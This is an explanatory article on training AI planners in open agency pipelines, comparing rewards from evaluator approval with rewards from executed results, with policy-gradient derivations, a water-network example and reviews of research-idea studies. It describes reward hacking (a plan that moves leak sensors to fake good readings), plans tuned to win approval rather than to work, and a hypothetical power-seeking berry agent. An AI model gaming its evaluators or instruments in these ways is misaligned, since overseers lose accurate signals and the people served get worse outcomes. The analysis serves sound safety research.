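# Training AI Planners on Approval or on Executed Results in Open Agency Pipelines

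## What is an open agency pipeline, and where can results enter training?

An open agency pipeline is a way of organizing AI systems so that no single system both chooses a plan and carries it out. A planner proposes plans. An evaluator, which can be a person, an AI system or both, scores the plans and approves or rejects them. An executor then carries out an approved plan. The idea comes from AI safety research, where much of the earlier worry was about one powerful system forming its own plans out of sight and acting on them.

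The name comes from Eric Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasted that "unitary agent" with a model closer to how organizations build factories or develop drugs. People state a goal as a prompt. Generative models, which produce varied outputs on request, propose many different plans, most of which are never used. Separate critics compare the plans. Executors with limited tasks, schedules and budgets carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitors watch what happens and guide revisions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later Drexler essay, restates the model and specifies that people choose between plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs.

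Suppose a town's water network is leaking. The water department asks for repair plans, several models write them, other models and an engineer critique them, the council chooses one, and crews and control software carry it out street by street. If the leaks persist after the first few streets, the town revises the plan. Drexler does not recommend such an elaborate process for every task, since a single agent works well enough for driving a car or playing a board game.

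The open agency model is a role architecture, meaning that it defines roles but leaves open which systems fill them. A large and very capable model may take any role, or all of them, since in Drexler's words "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Safety therefore depends on three constraints rather than on weak components: the planner cannot act, the executor has no influence over the goal, and plans must be clear enough for someone else to carry out. One skeptical commenter on the essay pointed out that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. Another saw strong pressure inside such an agency to win larger budgets, whatever its members intend.

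The essay says little about how the planner becomes good at planning. Its planners are models that learned by prediction, as language models do from text, and its only remark about further training, in a footnote, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could adapt models to roles. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) was asked whether his picture was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning. He answered yes, and described reinforcement learning as a technique developers use to produce a system, with learning separable from competent performance. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* summarizes the same view as "train, then deploy", meaning that a frozen model does its job without modifying itself.

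That settles when learning should happen, but not what the planner should learn from. The question is hard to avoid because anyone who runs such a pipeline accumulates the data a developer would want for training: thousands of plans, with records of which were approved and how the executed ones turned out. One commenter on Drexler's essay argued that only selecting among proposals wastes the evaluator's effort. The commenter reasoned that picking one plan out of four billion conveys just four bytes about what people prefer, while a serious plan contains kilobytes, and that repeated feedback on pairs of proposals would convey far more. The commenter did not say whether that feedback should change the planner itself or only its next draft.

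### Policy, reward and policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and giving it scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, actions that led to more reward become more common, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

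For a planner built on a language model, the request takes the place of the temperature, and the whole written plan that of the heater switch. The policy is the probability the planner gives to each possible plan for a request. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the usual set-up for language models, a complete attempt consists of one request and one response, and the response gets a single score.

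Policy-gradient methods turn scores into changes of the weights. The planner writes a plan and receives a score for it. The training program works out which small change in the weights would make that plan more likely, multiplies the change by the score, and applies it. In symbols:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{plan} \mid \text{request})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for the policy. The part beginning with ∇ is the direction to change the weights to make the plan more likely, and Lambert describes Ψ as how good the plan was. The update makes the plan more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers usually subtract some average first, so that Ψ measures how well a plan did compared with other plans. A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same request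 and compares their scores.

The score in the formula can come from any source, such as a count of leaks, an engineer's rating, or another model's prediction of that rating. This is why training on approval and training on results can look so similar when written as formulas. A reward model is a model that has learned to produce such scores. In RLHF, developers collect people's preferences between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

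### The routes from feedback to the planner

Feedback can reach a planner in at least these ways:

- Copying approved plans: developers train the planner to imitate plans the evaluator accepted.
- Approval as reward: the evaluator's judgment before execution serves as the score in reinforcement learning.
- Measured results as reward: the executor carries out the plan, and whatever the instruments record afterwards serves as the score.
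- Results through the evaluator: measured results train the evaluator, and the evaluator's scores then train the planner.
- Results through the developers: developers compare planners by how their plans turned out, and keep the better planner.

Researchers have built or proposed versions of all of these, mostly for planners that write research ideas or outline solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Their training loops have no council choosing between plans, so each is at most part of an open agency, but feedback flows the same way.

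Copying is the simplest training method. Developers draw many responses from a model, keep those a reward model scores highest, and train on them as if they were worked examples. Lambert calls this rejection sampling. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for formal planning problems, suggests periodically retraining the agent on its own latest runs, keeping only those an automatic verifier accepted. It also suggests using the same accept-or-reject signal as a reinforcement learning reward.

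Approval is most attractive as a reward where execution is slow, expensive or dangerous. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. For each research goal, another model wrote a ten-item checklist based on a published paper. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against the checklist, which the planner never saw, and the reward came mainly from the share of items satisfied. *TIGER* (2026) scores research ideas with a fixed reward model fitted to one researcher's taste, with no further input from that researcher. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral wording, which should make it harder to earn reward through polished writing alone.

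Training a planner on measured results requires something to carry out its plans. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an automated executor that turns a research idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a benchmark score. They used the score to train the model that proposed the idea and left the executor unchanged. This is plain outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which behavior becomes more likely in proportion to the measured results that followed it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined results with a reward model's approval. Half of the planner's reward was for a correct final answer from a frozen executor. The other half was the reward model's score for the planner's reasoning, multiplied by how much that reasoning raised the executor's success rate, so good-looking reasoning earned nothing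 extra unless it also helped.

Results can also enter training indirectly, through a model that learns to predict them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had gathered more citations. The judge then compared ideas from a second model in tournaments, and the share of comparisons an idea won was the second model's reward. Nobody carried out those ideas, but the judge had learned from the citations of real papers, so its approval is closer to a forecast. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which human researchers carried out ideas written by people and by AI, similarly proposes using its kind of data to train a model that predicts an idea's effectiveness, then using that model as the reward.

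Developers can select a planner based on results without using any reward. Si and colleagues also compared how ideas from several models performed, using GPT-5 as the executor for all of them. If a laboratory ran such a comparison and kept the best-performing model, results would shape its planner without ever entering a training update.

A pipeline can separate its roles and still train them together. In *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for mathematics and coding, a critic scores each plan, and the solver sees only plans that score at least 0.3 out of 1. The planner's own reward depends on the critic's score and correct formatting, not on results. But all the roles run on one shared language model, and training updates that model on every role's reward. The solver's reward depends mostly on whether the final answer was right, so results still affect the weights that write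 the plans. Drexler's point that one model may fill several roles raises little concern while the model is frozen. Once training starts, it matters a good deal which roles share weights, because a reward for one role can change how the others behave.

### Revising a plan and retraining a planner

Monitoring in an open agency already uses results. If the first repaired street still leaks, somebody tells the planner and asks for a new plan. This doesn't change the planner's weights, so the next town to ask for a plan gets the same planner.

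Si and colleagues tried both uses of results with the same kind of executor. In what they call evolutionary search, they put the scores of earlier ideas in the prompt, and the model proposed new ideas and variations on the successful ones without any change to its weights. Within ten rounds, the search found a method for training a small model in mathematics that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. In the reinforcement learning version, they used the executor's scores to update the proposing model's weights.

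Freezing a planner does not stop a pipeline from optimizing for measured results, because a long enough cycle of trying, measuring and revising will also select for plans that measure well, including any that fool the instruments. In a search, the effect of this selection is stored in a written record that people can read, edit or delete, and deleting it leaves the original planner. Retraining puts the effect in the planner's weights, where it can affect plans for jobs unrelated to the one that supplied the score, and nobody can simply read what the planner has learned.

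### Three plans for the water network

Suppose the town's planner can propose three plans. The town scores an executed plan by the number of leaks its sensors report afterwards, and fewer reported leaks means a higher score. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | Approval probability | Measured result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuasive but weak plan | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
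| Plan that moves the leak sensors | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Approval probability is the chance that the evaluator approves the plan before execution. The measured result is the town's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. True value is the plan's actual worth to the town on the same scale, and nothing in the pipeline records it.

The sound repair replaces the worst pipes, but it is expensive and closes streets, so the evaluator rejects it fairly often. The persuasive plan is well written and easily approved, but it patches the wrong joints, and the sensors then show how little it achieved. For both of these plans, the measured result equals the true value. The last plan moves the sensors away from the oldest mains, perhaps described as a monitoring upgrade, and the evaluator approves it half the time. Reports of leaks then nearly vanish, though the pipes keep leaking. Rewarding that plan for its score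 would be a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. The planner need not be aiming at the score, since it may have written the plan by chance. Whether training would then give it that aim is a separate question.

A different plan ranks first in each column. The persuasive plan gets the evaluator's highest score, the plan that moves the sensors gets the best sensor readings, and the sound repair ranks first only in the column that the town cannot see.

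## Is training on approval a form of reinforcement learning?

Training on approval is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers who reward a planner each time the evaluator approves a plan are using the evaluator as the reward model. Developers who only fine-tune the planner on its approved plans are also doing reinforcement learning, even though they never compute a reward. Both methods raise the approval rate, which doesn't help a town with leaking pipes unless the approved plans also work when carried out.

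### The gradient of the approval rate

Let π(p) be the probability that the planner proposes plan p, and A(p) the probability that the evaluator approves it. The expected approval rate is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\,A(p)$$

Training changes π but leaves A alone as long as the evaluator stays the same. The direction that raises J fastest is therefore the sum of A(p)∇π(p) over every plan the model could write, which nobody can compute. The standard way round this is the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over plans the planner actually writes:

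$$\nabla J = \sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\,A(p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(p)\big]$$

This is the policy-gradient update with approval in place of Ψ. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives the same expression for language models with an arbitrary reward. The update can be used without knowing A(p), because the evaluator's verdict on a single plan is 1 or 0, and many such verdicts average to A(p).

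Suppose the town's planner starts by proposing its three plans equally often. The approval rate is then (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.67. Relative to that average, the sound repair scores −0.07, the persuasive plan +0.23, and the plan that moves the sensors −0.17. So the first update makes the sound repair less likely, even though the evaluator approves it more often than not. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction of the update. It only makes it easier to see that, because the probabilities must add up to one, a plan can become more likely only if others become less likely.

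### Copying approved plans

Now suppose the town's developers find reinforcement learning too fiddly and turn to rejection sampling, fine-tuning the planner on the approved plans from a large batch of its own. Fine-tuning raises the log probability of whatever text is in the training set. If π₀ is the planner that wrote the batch, plan p turns up among the approved plans in proportion to π₀(p)A(p), so the developers are maximizing

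$$F(\theta) = \sum_p \pi_0(p)\,A(p)\,\log\pi_\theta(p), \qquad \nabla F = \sum_p \pi_0(p)\,A(p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(p)$$

At the start of fine-tuning, π is still π₀, so the gradient of F equals the gradient of the approval rate. (Averaging over the approved plans alone, as developers normally would, divides the gradient of F by the approval rate, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.) A rejected plan contributes nothing to F because it isn't in the data, and nothing to a policy gradient because its reward is zero.

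In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that ended in the right answer, then had the new model write the next batch. They noted that with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient drops the same attempts as this filter. They described their method as only an approximation of the policy gradient, since it always took the model's likeliest answer instead of a random sample and took many training steps on each batch. The loop also stalled on questions that the model never got right. A planner that copies its own approved plans has the same weakness, because it can't learn to prefer a plan that it never proposes. *STaR* got around this by showing the model the answer and having it reason backwards. With that addition, a model with 6 billion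 parameters scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times as large.

After the first step the two kinds of training come apart, because the approved plans are the work of the old planner and the policy gradient wants plans from the new one. How far apart? For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio of new to old probabilities gives

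$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; J(\theta_0) + \sum_p \pi_0(p)\,A(p)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_0(p)}$$

The right-hand side is F plus a constant, so fine-tuning on approved plans raises a lower bound on the approval rate. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) states the general result for filtered data and sparse rewards, and shows that reweighting the examples as the model changes brings the bound closer to the true objective. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of bound, which equals the true objective only at the starting policy. For the town, the bound guarantees an approval rate of at least 68.8% after one round of exact filtering, and the actual rate is 71%.

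Not everyone agrees that training on approved plans is reinforcement learning. *RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical analysis of STaR, holds that the method's training dynamics differ fundamentally from those of policy-gradient methods, so proofs about one don't simply carry over to the other. The dynamics do seem to differ. Filtering ignores how bad the rejected plans were, and Le Roux and colleagues point out that a model trained only on its successes stays closer to the model that produced them, which limits its progress until it generates a new batch. These differences affect how quickly and stably a planner learns, but they don't change its reward.

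The argument depends on the planner having written the plans, because selection among the planner's own attempts is what makes copying a form of reinforcement learning. If the town's engineers write a thousand repair plans and the planner copies them, it is learning to imitate engineers, and the calculation above no longer shows that copying improves on an earlier planner's approval rate.

### Five rounds of filtering

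One round of filtering has a mild effect. If fine-tuning reproduces the approved plans perfectly, each plan's new share is its old share times its approval probability, rescaled so the shares total 100%. The persuasive plan's share rises from 33% to 45%, and training longer on the same batch won't raise it further. The effect builds when the developers repeat the process with plans from the new planner. If all plans start with equal shares, then after t rounds each plan's share is proportional to A to the power t, where A is its approval probability.

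| Rounds of filtering | Sound repair | Persuasive but weak plan | Plan that moves the leak sensors | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 68.1% | 11.7% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.5% | 84.9% |

Multiplying each choice's probability by its value and rescaling is also a known way to describe a policy gradient. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) splits the method into a step that works out a better policy and a step that fits the model to it, and *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) gives the better policy as exactly this product. Real planners fall short of the table in the fitting step, because a model that can't represent the improved shares, or that sees only a few hundred plans per round, will at best get close to them.

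*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people pick their favorites from a model's output and developers train the next model on those picks. If people choose from a large enough selection, each round multiplies an item's share by e to the power r, where r is the item's reward. The paper shows that t such rounds give the same model as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. When r is the logarithm of approval, this is the town's rule. Five rounds of copying approved plans therefore produce the same planner as RLHF with log approval as the reward and a penalty strength of 1/5, and each further round lowers the equivalent penalty.

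If the process runs long enough, only the highest-reward items that the first model could produce remain. Ferbach and colleagues also found in image experiments that the process amplified the reward model's biases. Mixing in older data limits these effects. If half of every training batch came from the town's original planner, the persuasive plan's share would level off at about 45% instead of approaching 100%.

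Restarting from the original model each time doesn't have that effect, because the selection is in the data. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recent system for training agents that operate computers, restarts every round from the same base model but trains it on all the verified runs collected so far. When this stops helping, it switches to explicit reinforcement learning, with rewards from execution results. Its verifiers check what an agent did on a real machine, so the score is a measured result rather than approval, but the sequence shows how naturally filtering leads to reinforcement learning in current practice.

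### What happens after approval

Everything described so far is one-step learning, in which the planner writes a plan and the evaluator's verdict alone determines its score. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The update to the planner's weights is the same whether the executor carries out the plan well, badly, or not at all.

The example supports this. Over the five rounds, the average approval probability of the planner's proposals rises from 0.67 to 0.85, while their average measured result falls from 0.65 to 0.37 and their average true value falls slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The plan with the best sensor readings nearly disappears, which would be unlikely if training rewarded those readings. Training has instead selected the planner for its effect on the evaluator, which is a different failure from selecting it for its effect on the sensors.

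All of this assumes that A stays fixed and comes before execution. If an evaluator waits for results before approving, or learns from past projects which plans tend to work, then A depends on results, and those results affect the planner's training through the same formula.

### Can approval be rewritten as reward?

When a planner decides what to do step by step instead of handing over one complete plan, it matters whether each choice gets credit only for its own score or also for what comes later. In 2020, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued over whether approval is any safer than reward in this setting. They were debating myopic training, a proposal to credit each step only with its own immediate score. Ngo doubted that it was worth the trouble.

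Part of Ngo's case is a piece of algebra. Let M(s,a) be the evaluator's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\,\max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner counts the future. The long-run value of an action, in the usual definition, is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next. Ngo put M in the place of long-run value and solved for the reward. A far-sighted learner trained on R will therefore value every action at exactly its approval, and will choose as the myopic learner does.

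Suppose a job lasts two weeks and γ is 1. In the first week the town can replace a water main, which has an approval of 0.6, or patch it, which has 0.7. The best action in the second week has an approval of 0.9 after a replacement and 0.5 after a patch. Myopic training favors patching, 0.7 to 0.6. Ngo's formula gives replacement a reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and patching a reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Nothing follows the second week, so rewards there are just the approvals, and the totals are 0.6 for replacement and 0.7 for patching, the same ranking as in myopic training. Without the conversion, a learner that adds up approvals gets 1.5 for replacement and 1.2 for patching, so it chooses replacement and learns to reach situations in which approval is easy to get.

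So a developer has to know whether the evaluator's scores are plain rewards or already account for the future. TAMER, an early system for learning from a human trainer, chooses whatever action it predicts the trainer will score highest. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) observes that one can read such scores as examples of long-run value. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer gives plain rewards instead, because it treats them as if they already accounted for the future. The opposite mistake may be common in RLHF. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the possibility that people's preferences reflect how far each piece of behavior fell short of the best available, while developers treat them as reward.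 It also examines why this mistake so often does little harm.

Ngo also argued that using approval to train a planner to do something difficult well requires an evaluator who can predict what each action will lead to and judge how good that would be. This amounts to computing a reward mentally, and Ngo asked why the evaluator shouldn't just wait and see what happens. For example, a program can tell who won a game of Go, but scoring each of AlphaGo's moves as it was made would have required someone who understood those moves. Ngo guessed that this would have delayed the project by years or decades.

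Ngo also did not think that judging one step at a time would protect the evaluator from manipulation. A model might, for example, write a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda spread over the whole book. To judge the opening paragraph, the evaluator would have to imagine the rest of the book, and a detailed enough imagined version might have the same effect as the real one. Ngo conceded that this argument is weaker for systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. A planner in an open agency is closer to those systems than to a robot, but someone still has to foresee what its plans will do, such as how a plumbing repair will affect the pipes.

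Shah conceded much of this, agreeing that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, at least when there are few actions to choose from, and that approval requires more of the person giving it. Shah defended myopic training for cases where feedback is imperfect, arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behavior score well, while small errors in approval seldom do. One example was a boat-racing game in which a trained boat circled to collect points. Shah said a person approving the boat's actions one by one would never have approved of the circling.

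Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent gets a point for each berry, it has reason to gain resources and power, since these help with collecting berries as with almost any goal. If a supervisor instead approves each action according to how many berries it will probably lead to, and predicts well, actions that gain power also get approval, and the agent learns the same behavior. Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo thought that a supervisor who noticed this could equally well give the agent a bad reward. Shah agreed, but maintained that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

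The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the agent can't influence the training process, as Ngo acknowledged. The converted reward also depends on actions and generally can't be written as a score for outcomes alone, so it is unlike a count of leaks. Another participant in the discussion noted that the conversion works for any scores, including random numbers, and nobody expects training on random numbers to produce an agent that seeks power. For a planner that submits a single plan, there is no next situation, so the second term vanishes and the reward R is just the approval score M.

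Shah's claim is harder to pin down because it depends on what counts as a small error. Suppose every reward is off by at most ε over a job with H steps. A planner that follows the faulty rewards perfectly will end up at most 2Hε short of the best possible total. The same bound holds for a planner that perfectly follows an evaluator's approvals, if those approvals are estimates of long-run value that are each off by at most ε. Since the size of the errors doesn't distinguish the two cases, Shah's point must be about the kinds of mistakes people make. A berry count leaves out everything else people care about, while a person looking at a particular action can consider all of it. Ngo objected that one flaw in the process that generates approvals can corrupt many of them. An evaluator's bias toward good writing would be such a flaw.

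Shah and Ngo already agreed that myopic training needn't produce a system that thinks myopically. By the end, they also agreed that their remaining disagreement was about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. The water network example suggests that the answer depends on the decision. An engineer who understands that a plan will move the leak sensors can reject it without predicting any leaks. But to tell the sound repair from the merely persuasive one, the engineer has to predict which joints will fail. Shah's argument therefore looks strongest when approval is used to veto plans, and Ngo's when it is used to rank plans that are all permissible. Neither offered measurements of how well people do either task.

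### One verdict or a verdict on every step

An evaluator can approve a plan as a whole or score each step. Researchers who work on reasoning models use "outcome supervision" to mean a single score for the complete attempt and "process supervision" to mean scores for the individual steps. These terms can be confusing here because approval of a finished plan counts as outcome supervision even if nobody executes the plan.

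It seems obvious that a single score should be much harder to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that in an important case it isn't, or not by much. Their learner has a fixed collection of past attempts, each with only a total score. It fits a model that assigns a reward to every step, so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then learns from these step rewards as if somebody had supplied them. For any new policy π, the error in its predicted value is at most of the order of

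$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of reward models under consideration, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage: the largest factor by which the new policy takes any particular step more often than the policy that produced the data.

The surprising term in the bound is C. Earlier analyses compared whole attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely to make the relevant choice at each of ten steps, it can be 1,024 times as likely to produce a particular complete attempt, and the data needed would grow accordingly. The proof replaces that factor with one closer to 2. This adds a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps, and in this bound the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of H.

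For language-model planners, the result may help less than it seems to. Jia and colleagues note that when a model writes word by word and each situation includes all the text so far, coverage of steps is essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts, so the gap their proof closes doesn't exist in that setting. The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that gathers its own data as it goes. They found an efficient method for a broad class of problems, but also a problem with only two steps in which learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step scores. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can leave the learner stuck where it gathers no useful data.

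None of these results shows whether the score is a good one. In the theorem, the step scores and the total come from the same true reward, and the total is the sum of the step scores. People who argue for judging plans step by step on safety grounds usually assume the opposite, that a person looking at one step will notice things that a score for the whole plan would miss. If the town's evaluator overrates well-written plans, the theorem still applies to the overrated scores, and a more efficient learner reaches the persuasive plan after fewer verdicts.

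## How well does approval predict what a plan achieves?

The water network's planner got worse because its evaluator overrated a weak plan and never learned the result. Measuring how often real evaluators make that mistake takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the plans, including those the evaluators rated low.

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford did this for research ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, published in June 2025. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for new ways to prompt language models, some written by other experts and the rest by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The Stanford team recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and randomly assigned each an idea without revealing its source. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours writing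 the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
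| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scoring effectiveness before execution had to predict how well the method would work, while those scoring it afterwards could judge from the experimental results. After execution, effectiveness scores fell by almost two points for the AI ideas and by almost nothing for the human ideas, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003).

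Evaluators expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ideas, but the study found that the AI ideas did no better. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. If each idea counts once, the final difference between human and AI ideas isn't significant on any measure. Human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty if each review counts separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence.

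### What a weak correlation means for training

For training, a drop in the average score isn't a problem in itself, since overrating every plan equally doesn't change the expected direction of a policy-gradient update. What matters is whether the plans with higher approval turn out better. One round of exact filtering on approval A changes the average value V of the planner's plans by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[V] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,V)}{\mathbb{E}[A]} \;=\; \frac{\rho\,\sigma_A\,\sigma_V}{\mathbb{E}[A]}$$

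where ρ is the correlation between approval and value across the plans the planner currently writes, and the σs measure how much each varies. In the water example the correlation starts out barely positive. The first round lifts the average true value from 0.367 to 0.370, and every later round lowers it, because the mix of plans has changed.

The Stanford team found weak correlations between scores given before and after execution. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For overall scores, it was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward (−0.32). If the correlation between approval and results were 0.17 for some planner, a round of training on approval would improve its results about a sixth as much as training on a perfect forecast with the same average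 and spread.

That figure is very uncertain, though. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.17 is roughly −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree about finished projects, which pulls the measured correlation toward zero. So the evaluators may have been moderately good at ranking ideas of the same kind. They did worse at comparing the two kinds. A planner able to write in either style would have learned from their scores to write like the AI agent, without any justification in the results.

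The AI ideas seem to have fallen so far mainly because reviewers looked at different things before and after execution. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they commented on disappointing results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. A careful evaluator could have caught some of these problems earlier, such as one AI proposal's reliance on a dataset that doesn't exist, but it is much harder to tell on paper whether a new prompt will beat a simple one. Changes made to the projects don't explain much of the fall, because participants made about three to each project, whatever its source. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned study of human raters with automatic scoring, which removed something early reviewers had liked, but dropping those six leaves the conclusions unchanged.

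Executed results are also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, they depend partly on the skill of whoever implements it. Reviewers in the Stanford study rated the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, with equally good code, which makes the comparison between the groups fairer. But differences in skill within each group would still weaken the correlations.

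All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave newer models the prior work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Connecting separate lines of work motivated between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Newer models evidently still favor a few kinds of idea. But Chen, Zhao and Cohan didn't execute any of the ideas, so their results don't show whether evaluators still overrate the newer models' ideas.

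A small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) included execution. Human raters scored ideas from the paper's method and ideas from Claude as equally good. An automated pipeline then ran experiments on ten ideas per method, and the reports from the paper's method ranked first. However, the pipeline shifted some ideas toward interpretability research while refining them, so the results partly reflect plans that nobody had approved. The Stanford team prevented this in its own study by banning changes to an idea's method.

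### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two ideas tested in the same paper had done better on more benchmarks, a narrower question than reviewers usually face. For each of five topics in language research, they recruited five researchers with relevant backgrounds. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Choosing the best forecaster on each topic after the fact raised accuracy only to 60%. The experts often favored a mathematically complex idea when the simpler one had won.

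A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for searching papers, got 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on the full test set. Models without that fine-tuning did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar 77.1% for a much smaller fine-tuned model. So the text of an idea contains clues to how it will turn out, and experts miss many of them. The evidence for unpublished ideas is weaker. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons from the Stanford study. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

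These pairs may be harder than most decisions a pipeline faces. Somebody had thought each idea worth testing and reporting, so the pairs included few hopeless ideas. An evaluator who can't rank two competent repair plans might still reject a plan that calls for pipes that aren't manufactured.

### Research planners trained on checklists

A checklist should help with that sort of flaw because it directs the evaluator's attention to particular features of the plan. To make the checklists that Goel and colleagues used, the language model Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three insights from each published paper. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem the researchers had faced, fifteen features a good plan would need, and a sample solution. Claude 4 Sonnet cut the features to ten and kept the best of the three sets. For a goal about automatically improving software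 tool documentation, some items repeated stated requirements, such as full automation, while others required things the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

The frozen grader saw the sample solution as well as the checklist. Models of its size tended to grade leniently, so the developers made it list the plan's weaknesses first. It then checked the part of the plan relevant to each checklist item against seven general guidelines, such as being specific or using money and effort efficiently, and named any that part violated. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader named none. Longer plans tend to cover more items, so a plan of more than 750 words lost one point, the value of a perfect checklist score.

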